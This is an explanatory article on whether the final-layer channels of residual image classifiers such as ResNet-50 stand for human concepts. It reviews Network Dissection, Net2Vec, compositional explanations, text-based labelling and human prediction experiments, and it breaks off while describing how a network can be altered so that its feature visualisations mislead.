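# Do the final-layer channels of residual image classifiers stand for human concepts?

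## What the final layer computes and what the claim about its channels says

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a category from a fixed list. In a convolutional neural network, each layer slides small sets of learned weights, called filters, over the output of the layer before, and each filter produces a map of how strongly the image matched it at each position. A channel is one coordinate of a layer's output, and it too is a map over positions. People who study these networks keep finding channels that seem to respond to something with a name, such as a wheel or a dog's face. According to *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024), the common view in the field is that such units correspond to concepts people can interpret. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that the networks probably learn some human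 concepts, but that they do not represent them in single units.

Residual networks, or ResNets, are convenient for testing the idea because very little computation separates their last channels from their output. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ResNet-50 has 50 layers of weights and ends in 2,048 channels.

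### From the last stage to the class scores

ResNet-50 takes a 224×224-pixel crop as input. As the image passes through the network, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows. The last stage receives 1,024 channels, each a 14×14 map, and turns them into 2,048 channels, each a 7×7 map. This stage consists of three blocks, each with three convolutions. The first, a 1×1 convolution, mixes the channels at each position separately and reduces their number to 512. A 3×3 convolution then combines neighbouring positions, and another 1×1 convolution expands the result to 2,048 channels.

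A skip connection carries the block's input $x$ around these convolutions and adds it, channel by channel, to their output $F(x)$, giving $F(x) + x$. In the first block of the stage, where the sizes change, the skip connection applies a 1×1 convolution to make the input match the output. In the other two blocks it copies the input unchanged. He and colleagues added these connections because very deep networks trained badly without them. For example, a plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than a plain 18-layer one. With a skip connection, if a block's convolutions don't help, training can push their weights towards zero and the input still passes through.

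A ReLU follows the addition. This function replaces negative values by zero in each channel separately. What comes out of the last one is the final layer: 2,048 maps of 49 numbers each, none of them negative. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer, the readout, turns these into 1,000 class scores. Write $a_k(x,y)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The score of class $c$ is then

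$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k, \qquad \bar a_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y),$$

where $w_{c,k}$ is the learned weight from channel $k$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant, the bias. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

The averaging discards location and extent. An activation of 49 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as an activation of 1 everywhere, so a small, intense response can give the readout the same input as a faint one across the whole picture.

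Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same kind of sum in modified versions of three older classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, but summed over positions instead of averaging and set the bias to zero. Because the order of summation does not matter, they could also split a class score by position and draw a heat map of where in the image it came from. The heat map follows from arithmetic alone, but they relied on earlier studies when they described each channel's map as showing the presence of some visual pattern. The formula holds even if a channel responds to no describable pattern.

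The 1,000 class scores match human categories by construction, because training adjusts the weights to make the scores agree with labels that people supplied. If the "tabby cat" score rises for tabby cats, that shows only that training worked. Nobody labels the 2,048 channels in the layer before the scores, so training does not directly impose any match between them and human concepts, which is why the question concerns that layer.

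The smaller ResNet-18 ends in the same way, but its last stage has two blocks of two 3×3 convolutions each, and its final layer has 512 channels. That is about one channel for every two classes, compared with about two per class in ResNet-50, so ResNet-18 has too few channels to give each class its own.

### A filter is not a channel

In a network without skip connections the two words are nearly interchangeable: a filter produces a map, the ReLU clips it, and the result is the channel. In a residual network they come apart. The last filter for channel $k$ writes only an increment $F_k$, which the block adds to $h_k$, the value of the same channel as the previous block left it:

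$$a_k = \max(0,\; h_k + F_k).$$

The incoming $h_k$ has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative, while the filter's output $F_k$ can have either sign. Suppose $h_k = 2$. If $F_k = 0$, the channel is still active, with a value of 2, although the filter added nothing. If $F_k = -3$, the sum is −1, and the final ReLU sets the channel to 0. Studying the filter's weights, or the images that activate the filter, therefore covers only one of the two contributions to the channel.

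How much that matters depends on the size of the increment. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured it in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. For every channel, he synthesised one image that strongly drove the incoming value and another that strongly drove the block's own output. He then divided the summed channel's response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means that the block lets its input through, and a low ratio means that it overwrites it. Many channels in the middle of the network lay in between, but all 512 channels of the last block fell in the lowest bin, below 0.25. So although the last block of ResNet-18 only adds an increment to its input, that increment mostly determines what each channel responds to most strongly.

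Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found something different in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Later blocks changed their input only slightly, and removing one usually reduced accuracy very little. The two findings may not conflict. One of the CIFAR networks had 18 blocks in its last stage, where ResNet-18 has two, and He and colleagues had already noticed on CIFAR-10 that each layer modifies the signal less when a network has more layers. ResNet-50 has three blocks in its last stage, so it is closer to ResNet-18, but neither study measured it.

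The distinction can also affect what a researcher finds. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), Longon identified channels in the middle blocks whose incoming value responded to a small version of a pattern, such as an oriented cylinder, and whose block output responded to a larger version. None of the nine ImageNet images that most strongly activated the incoming value were among the nine that most strongly activated the block output, and the top images for the summed channel were often a mix of the two kinds. Looking only at the filter would have revealed just one of the two sizes. He found no such channels in the last block.

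### One score from one channel or from several

A class score is a sum, so it can tell us little about how the evidence was divided among the channels. For example, a made-up network might have three channels, with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and a bias of −0.5 for the class "tractor". An image with channel averages of 2.4, 0 and 0 gets a tractor score of 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. An image with averages of 1, 1 and 1 gets the same score, since 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.9.

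In the first image, setting channel 1 to zero lowers the score to −0.5, which might suggest that the channel detects tractors or some part that tractors have. In the second image, setting it to zero leaves a score of 0.9, because the other two channels still provide most of the evidence. A network can classify well in either way, so we can't tell from high accuracy whether its channels stand for concepts and have to examine the channels themselves.

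### Two ways of looking at a channel

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied what they call the two most-used methods to nine models, including ResNet-50.

The simpler method is to collect top-activating images. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, ranks the images by how strongly each one drives the channel, and looks for what the top few share. These are real photographs, like those the network processes in use. But things in photographs often appear together. If the top nine images all show a wheel, they probably also show a road and the side of a car, and the ranking does not reveal which of these drives the channel. The top images are also a small and extreme sample, so a channel that appears to detect only wheels may respond at half strength to many other things.

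Feature visualisation generates an image that activates the channel instead of searching for one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the channel's activation, change the image a little in that direction, and repeat. (Longon found that in a ResNet the target has to be the value before the ReLU, because a channel stuck at zero often gives the procedure no direction to move in.) Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas photographs don't show this causal link between content and activation. Without constraints, however, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the channel but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising fine-grained noise or shifting and rotating the image slightly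 at each step, and these also help to shape the picture.

A single synthetic image can mislead too. The image generated for one GoogLeNet channel had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Fur texture described the channel better, and the photographs that activated it most broadly fit that description, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends this kind of double check in GoogLeNet's later layers, where channels start responding to several unrelated things.

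Freiesleben goes further, objecting that the synthetic picture changes with the starting noise and the chosen objective, that a person has to interpret it, and that people tend to find the concepts they are looking for. Even a correct interpretation would not show what the network does with the channel.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The channels stand for concepts" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be beside the point for another.

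**Every channel stands for one concept.** A channel that breaks this rule is called polysemantic because it responds to several things people regard as unrelated. For example, one well-known channel of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a channel that responds to several cases of one thing, such as dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The distinction depends on human judgement about which things are related.

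Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units represent concepts, but their own claim is more guarded. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, mostly in InceptionV1, they hold that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other combination of neurons, is understandable, and they describe polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that every channel stands for a human concept, so it is more useful to ask what share of the 2,048 channels stand for one.

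Freiesleben sets out two tests that a channel should pass to count as standing for a concept. It should be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it should change the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. The claim would be supported if most channels in a random sample passed both tests. Channels with unrelated top images would count against it, and so would channels that people can name but whose removal doesn't change how the network handles the thing named. The result also depends on what counts as a concept. Freiesleben accepts anything that at least one person uses and can communicate about, a definition so broad that a patient observer might find words for almost any channel.

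**Channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions do.** A direction is a weighted combination of channels, and each channel is itself a direction, along one axis. The channels together form a basis, a set of directions in which the layer's activity can be written, but there are endlessly many others. Neither the averaging nor the readout favours the channels over the rest. Put the 2,048 averages in a vector $\bar a$ and the weights in a matrix $W$, and mix the averages with any invertible matrix $A$. If the readout weights undo the mixing, every class score stays the same:

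$$W\bar a = (WA^{-1})(A\bar a).$$

If channels are special, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. To test whether they are special, one can apply the same matching procedure to the channels and to random directions in the same layer, then compare how often each matches a human concept. Equal rates would refute the claim, however impressive individual channels looked. A higher rate for channels would support it even if most channels matched nothing, so channels can be special even if the claim that every channel stands for a concept is false.

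**Concepts are readable from the layer but not from single channels.** On this view the layer uses a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many channels carries each concept. Three invented channels are enough to show how that works:

| In the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | (Channel 1 + Channel 2 − Channel 3) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
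| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel and fur | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every channel here is polysemantic, and no single channel is enough to tell whether a wheel is present. The combination in the last column always indicates this correctly, even when wheel and fur appear together. This example fits three concepts exactly into three channels. Superposition is the further hypothesis that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

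To support the claim for a given concept, a simple classifier that uses all 2,048 averages should recognise the concept in new images, and the best single channel should do clearly worse. If one channel does as well as the whole layer, the claim fails for that concept. The classifier's success would show that the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Freiesleben's demand for a functional role therefore applies to combinations of channels as much as to single channels.

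## Matching channels to labelled concepts

If a channel stands for wheels, it should be active where a photograph shows a wheel and inactive elsewhere. Researchers can check this for thousands of channels at once if they have photographs in which people have already outlined the wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this check into a procedure. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied it to more networks and discussed the procedure's biases at greater length.

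### How the score works

Bau and colleagues first merged five existing datasets into one called Broden. It has more than 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts, which fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

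The procedure for a single channel $k$ runs as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks, interpolating between positions, and mark the pixels that reach $T_k$. These pixels are the channel's firing area, $M_k$.
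4. For each concept $c$, compare the firing area with the labelled area $L_c$ by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

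The sums run over images $x$, so a few perfect matches alone cannot produce a high score. They include only images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$, because some of the merged datasets have no labels in certain categories.

Each channel gets its own threshold, so all channels in a layer fire on the same share of positions, however strong their activations are. That share is only 0.5%, or about one position for every four images on a 7×7 map like those of ResNet-50's final layer. The score therefore measures only a channel's strongest responses, although the readout also receives the moderate ones.

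Bau and colleagues score a layer by counting the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, a count they call the number of unique detectors. Ten channels labelled "dog" add only one to this count.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose that, out of 100,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,000 and the channel fires on 500. For an IoU of 0.04, the overlap $n$ has to satisfy $n/(1{,}500-n) = 0.04$, which gives about 58 pixels. About 88% of the pixels on which the channel fires therefore lie outside the concept.

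A channel that fired at random would do far worse than this. Only 1% of its firing area, or 5 pixels, would fall on the concept, for an IoU of $5/1{,}495 \approx 0.0033$. The detector threshold is about twelve times that. So a channel that barely passes has a real statistical link to the concept, but it is far from firing only on that concept.

The same threshold demands different things for concepts of different sizes:

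| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU expected by chance | Share of firing area on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 12% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 42% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 81% | 0.05 |

The last column follows from the fixed firing area. If a channel fires on 0.5% of pixels and all of them show a concept that covers 10%, the IoU is only 0.05. No channel could pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5%. The table simplifies the real procedure, which scores each category on its own subset of images, but it shows that the threshold is easier to meet for small things than for large ones.

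When Zhou and colleagues counted a larger share of activations as firing, more channels received labels for colours, textures and large regions. Two AlexNet channels that matched paintings and horses when the share was 0.5% both matched "brown" best at larger shares. Zhou and colleagues prefer the small share because it picks out specific concepts, but someone interested in a channel's whole range of activity could reasonably prefer a larger one.

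### Detectors in residual networks

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. ResNet-152 is a deeper relative of ResNet-50 and also has 2,048 final channels. It had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on Places365, whose 365 classes are kinds of scene such as kitchens and coasts, produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes. Broden may also favour scene-trained networks, because hundreds of its labels are names of scenes.

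Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second. They also report an IoU above 0.25 for the best bus and aeroplane detectors in the ResNet and DenseNet trained on Places365.

ResNet-152 ranks first partly because of its size, since a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG ranked first. They list this bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of their measure. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and gave the network the same ending as a ResNet, with averaged channels and one linear readout. Accuracy on Places365 hardly changed, but many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

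They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout and still came first. Either their depth and width outweigh this effect, or the AlexNet result doesn't carry over to ResNets, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The training data also affect which concepts appear. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365. About 54% of the channels in the last convolutional layer kept their label. Among the rest, one channel that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls, and two other dog channels came to match horses and cows. The old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture. So a list of detectors for ResNet-152 on Places365 is a poor guide to what the channels of an ImageNet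 ResNet-50 respond to, even though the two final layers have the same size.

Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain individual decisions. They trained a new linear classifier on the averaged final channels of the Places365 ResNet-152 to recognise human actions, then ranked the channels by weight times activation for the predicted action. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "gardening", the top channels were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. For another gardening photograph, which the classifier mislabelled "cutting vegetables", a table channel was responding to the ground. These explanations are plausible, but the examples were selected, and the explanations depend on each label describing what its channel responded to in that photograph.

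### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The check used an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier set of scenes, and not a ResNet. Three people had previously written short descriptions of each channel after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Other raters decided whether these descriptions were valid, and channels with valid descriptions counted as interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 channels (76%) were interpretable by this standard.

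For each of those 194 channels, raters then saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, along with either the automatic label or the human description. They judged whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing where it came from. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden's words for colours and textures fitted few of the early channels well.

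The journal version breaks the result down by type of concept. In the last convolutional layer, the automatic labels did about as well as people on scenes (86% against 81%), somewhat worse on objects (75% against 90%) and far worse on textures (39% against 96%). Some errors are easy to understand. For example, the procedure labelled a channel in the previous layer "crosswalk", whereas a person had written "horizontal lines". Crosswalks have horizontal lines, so the area where the channel fires overlaps with them, but the label is too narrow.

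Raters in this check saw only the images that activated a channel most strongly, and this limitation matters more than the percentages. If a channel's top 15 patches all showed lamps but its weaker responses were to mushrooms, raters would accept "lamp" without ever seeing a mushroom.

### Is the match good enough?

Freiesleben thinks the evidence is much weaker than it looks. He points out that even the best channels shown have an IoU of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04 without explaining why. He adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's channels pass this threshold, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel, while up to 37 channels share the label "airplane".

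Bau and colleagues say that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This justifies using a threshold of 0.04 to compare networks, but an IoU of 0.05 isn't enough to show that a channel stands for the concept it matches.

But he reads an IoU of 30% as meaning that the regions "match only to 30%", which understates how selective the best channels are. If a concept covers 1% of pixels, a channel with that IoU has about 69% of its firing area on the concept. The score is low mainly because the channel fires on only about a third of the concept's area, partly because the method counts only the top 0.5% of activations.

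His remark about the small fraction of channels is hard to reconcile with his other figures. A quarter of 1,197 concepts is about 300. Each channel gets only one label, so if he counts as Bau and colleagues do, at least 300 of the 2,048 channels (about 15%) must pass. He also says that most concepts are linked to many channels, so the true share would have to be well above 15%. There is some independent evidence from a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports that the average channel in its final layer had an IoU of 0.059 with its best single concept. That average is above the threshold, though it doesn't show how many channels pass.

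The usual reply to Freiesleben is that Broden is incomplete. A channel that responds to something Broden doesn't label will score badly, even if its meaning is clear to a person. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. They also mention a channel that detects only the legs of wooden stools, which would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a match. This is a good answer to the complaint that many channels match no labelled concept.

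Missing labels can't explain why the other three-quarters of Broden's concepts have no matching channel. Some of those concepts may be useless for the network's task, and some may be too large to reach an IoU of 0.04. The remaining possibility is that the network represents them across several channels.

The 37 "airplane" channels count against a one-to-one match between channels and concepts, but each could still stand for something. Broden uses one label for aeroplanes seen from any angle, and Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors for the same object in one network often respond to different appearances of it. The label count alone can't show whether the 37 channels respond to different things, such as tails, cockpits and distant silhouettes, or all respond to the same thing. They would share a label in the first case because Broden's vocabulary is too coarse, and in the second because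 the network would be storing one concept redundantly.

Even a good match shows only that the channel is active when the concept is present, which is the first of Freiesleben's two tests. It doesn't show what role the channel plays in the predictions. A match also doesn't show by itself that channels correspond to concepts better than other directions do, although Bau and colleagues found far fewer matches after they randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

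### Matching a concept to several channels

Network Dissection takes a channel and finds the concept that best matches it. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead starts from a concept and tests how well a weighted combination of channels can detect it, compared with the best single channel. Part of the motivation was that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share channels. This argument applies strongly to AlexNet, which has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer. It applies less clearly to ResNet-50, whose 2,048 final-layer channels outnumber Broden's labels, although the network may need many concepts that Broden leaves out.

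They used the same top 0.5% threshold, so that each channel $k$ is either on or off at each position. For each concept they then learned one weight $w_k$ per channel and predicted the concept's region as

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the channel's activation map, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the channel is on and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as showing the concept if the result is above one half, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Negative weights are allowed, so a combination can use one channel to correct another. For example, a channel that fires on both cats and dogs becomes a better dog detector if a cat channel counts against it.

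Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured IoU on another. The separate test images matter because setting every other weight to zero always reproduces the best single channel. Matching or beating that channel on the training images would therefore be little evidence that combining channels helps. For a second task, deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, they used a weighted sum of averaged channel activations plus a bias, the same form as a ResNet's readout.

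In the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of the 682 concepts with pixel labels. In the whole-image task, it did so for 88.1% of 1,189 concepts. Segmentation improved two- to fourfold on average across AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, whether trained on ImageNet or Places365, and five- to sixfold in AlexNets trained without human labels. For individual concepts, the gain in IoU reached 0.4, as Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*.

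Most of the concepts for which the combination did worse had very few training images or covered only about 1% of the picture. With so little data, the learned weights fitted chance features of the training images, so these exceptions are probably not cases where a single channel matches the concept perfectly.

A good combination also needed far fewer than 256 channels. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, performance in the whole-image task stopped improving at about 50 channels for most categories and at about 15 for scenes. For outlining, 8 channels were enough for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For about 82% of concepts, channels with a higher individual IoU tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. So the best individual channel often contributes, but it leaves out much of what the layer encodes about the concept.

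The images that most strongly activate the best channel for a concept may not show that concept. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked photographs by how strongly they activated the best channel for "train", the first one that showed a train came 27th. For many other images of a labelled concept, the best channel did not reach its threshold anywhere, so its IoU was zero.

A single channel can also match several concepts. Thirteen of AlexNet's 256 channels had an IoU above 0.15 with more than one concept on both sets of images. One of them matched horse, sheep and cow, and its images suggest that it responds to the torsos of grazing animals. Another matched bicycle, steering wheel, labyrinth, paisley and swirly patterns, apparently because it responds to circular swirls. A channel that matches several labels is therefore not necessarily polysemantic, since the labels may share a visual property that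 Broden has no word for. Other cases are less clear, such as a channel that matched both washing machines and tunnels, which have little in common beyond a dark round opening.

None of these experiments used a ResNet, and their results may not extend to one. In AlexNet, three more layers of weights follow the last convolutional layer, so the network can recombine its channels several times. In ResNet-50, only the average and the linear readout follow it. This might encourage cleaner channels in the final layer, or it might make no difference, because a linear readout can use combinations of channels as easily as single ones.

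### Matching a channel to several concepts

Mu and Andreas still described single channels, but with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They applied this method to the 512 final channels of the Places365 ResNet-18, with 1,105 concepts and the same top 0.5% threshold. Theirs is one of the few studies of a residual classifier's final layer, although on a smaller network trained on scenes.

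They used beam search because there are too many possible formulas to try. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of these with every available concept, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Channel 106 shows what the longer descriptions add. Its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which would be just enough to count as a detector. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes pitch, volleyball court, baseball field and tennis court, and excludes football fields. The channel responds to sports grounds in general rather than bullrings in particular.

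Average IoU across all channels rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little more. Some increase was almost inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas also includes the short ones. The average is still low. If a formula covers 1% of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that about 27% of the firing area lies inside it. Mu and Andreas accept that much of the channels' behaviour remains unexplained. Possible reasons they suggest are noisy activations, channel errors and concepts missing from Broden.

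They then inspected 128 randomly chosen channels along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned some meaningful combination, and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated things. The 88 divide further:

| Judgement | Channels | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, and the words in the formula are related | 50 | 39% |
| One visual idea, but the words are unrelated | 28 | 22% |
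| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 8% |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% |

The 28 channels in the second row are the best evidence that incomplete labels matter. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images all contain vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The words in the formula seem unrelated, so an automatic count based on them alone would probably have classed this channel as polysemantic.

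The same example shows that the results depend heavily on who is judging. Mu and Andreas made the judgements themselves, and independent raters might have moved channels between the second row and the last, which together hold more than half of the sample. The 31% may also be too low, because the formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations.

The ResNet-18 also tended to be more accurate on images that activated more interpretable channels, meaning those with a higher IoU ($r = 0.31$). In a language model that Mu and Andreas tested in the same way, the relation was reversed ($r = -0.60$), because the units that were easiest to describe had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. So a good match with a labelled concept doesn't imply that the network is relying on something sensible.

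Beam search adds a further uncertainty because it can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best result. Checking every formula under Mu and Andreas's settings would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) avoid this by calculating an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. If that limit is below the best score found so far, they can drop the formula and all its extensions without losing the optimum. Their search takes about as long as beam search. With it, they found that 10–40% of the beam-search formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped in the images.

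This correction weakens any conclusion that depends on the exact words in a formula, including judgments about whether those words are related. The better formulas can only raise the IoU, so the claim that channels match combinations of concepts is at least as well supported as before.

### Labels in free text

All these methods need images in which someone has outlined the concepts. *CoSy* (2024) points out that this is a basic restriction of both Network Dissection and compositional explanations. The requirement also limits these methods to concepts chosen in advance. Newer methods avoid the need for outlines by using models trained on images and text.

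MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, describes each channel with a phrase rather than a word from a fixed list. They collected descriptions that people had written for the image regions that most strongly activate individual channels, and trained a model to produce such descriptions for new channels. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng (2023), uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score every word in a large list against every image in an unlabelled set. It then labels the channel with the word whose scores vary across the images most like the channel's activations do.

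Both methods could name the vertical rails that Broden has no word for, but they also introduce new sources of error. A description of the top-activating regions is based on an extreme sample. A word chosen by comparing whole images, without checking where in the image the channel is active as Network Dissection does, can name the setting instead of the thing. If a channel responds to rails and the rails are mostly in stations, "station" may fit the pattern of activations just as well.

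Methods that label channels with text also have no built-in way to leave a channel unlabelled. A caption model produces a phrase for every channel it receives, even one that responds to nothing in particular, and when a method chooses from a word list, some word always fits best. The share of channels with a text label therefore can't show how many stand for concepts unless someone tests the labels separately.

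One test of a channel's label gathers new images of what the label names and measures whether they activate the channel more than other images do. This catches wrong labels but would not catch incomplete ones. If a channel responds equally to wheels and fur, new pictures of wheels will activate it strongly, and the label "wheel" will pass. To discover that the channel also responds to fur, a researcher has to look through the full range of images that activate it, including those that activate it only moderately.

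## Testing whether people can predict what a channel responds to

Someone who understands a channel should be able to look at two new photographs and predict which one will activate it more. Researchers can test this without naming what the channel responds to, so the test works even for something like vertical rails, which a dataset may not label. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people's predictions this way in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later studies have used almost the same task.

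### The two-choice task

In each trial, one side of the screen shows a participant nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel strongly, states how confident they are, and then learns the answer. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

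Borowski and colleagues tested channels from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and averaged each channel's map into a single number. They measured this before the ReLU, so it could be negative. A weak image may therefore contain something that pushes the channel far below zero, and a participant can answer correctly by recognising that instead of the pattern that activates the channel. Three participants said the weak reference images were important to their decisions. ResNet-50's readout comes after the ReLU, so it receives zero from both strongly suppressed channels and inactive ones.

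The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 channels from nine layers. The reference images were photographs or feature visualisations, and some trials had none. The second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 channels. It also tested the effect of showing fewer reference images.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualisations |
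|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment) | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| One strong (second experiment) | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

The margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, participants' accuracy was close to 50%, so they could not work out the answer from the pairs of photographs alone.

These percentages overstate how often participants recognised the match, because a guess is right half the time. If participants recognise the match in a fraction $r$ of trials and guess in the rest, they get $r + (1-r)/2$ correct. By this rough model, participants who got 92% correct recognised the match in 84% of trials, and those who got 73% correct recognised it in 46%.

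Experts did no better than laypeople. People also did not do significantly better on nine channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on the 36 random ones. This is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative, although nine channels is a small sample.

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to find out how much people could learn from such images at best. The strong test photograph always ranked 91st to 110th out of 50,000 for its channel, and the weak one ranked in the bottom 20. The results therefore show how well people can tell the two extremes apart.

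Channels with high scores tended to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images. But Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not explain them. So people can sometimes predict a channel's response even when researchers who have studied its images can't say what it responds to.

### Why synthetic images help less

Ordinary photographs worked better than feature visualisations, even though feature visualisation is supposed to isolate what activates a channel. One possible reason is that the synthetic images produced activations about ten times as large as the strongest photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at the level that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. The recognisable synthetic images therefore depend on activation levels that the channel never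 reaches on photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a channel's behaviour in the two ranges can differ. They modified a GoogLeNet so that a unit would respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed something else, such as a doughnut. The modification works as follows:

1. A small added classifier decides whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. It is right 99.49% of the time.
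2. One new unit receives the signal from the network's feather unit, and another receives the signal from its doughnut unit.
3. Depending on the classifier's output, a large negative term pushes one of these two units below zero, and its ReLU then silences it.
4. The final unit adds the two together, so it carries the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for synthetic images.
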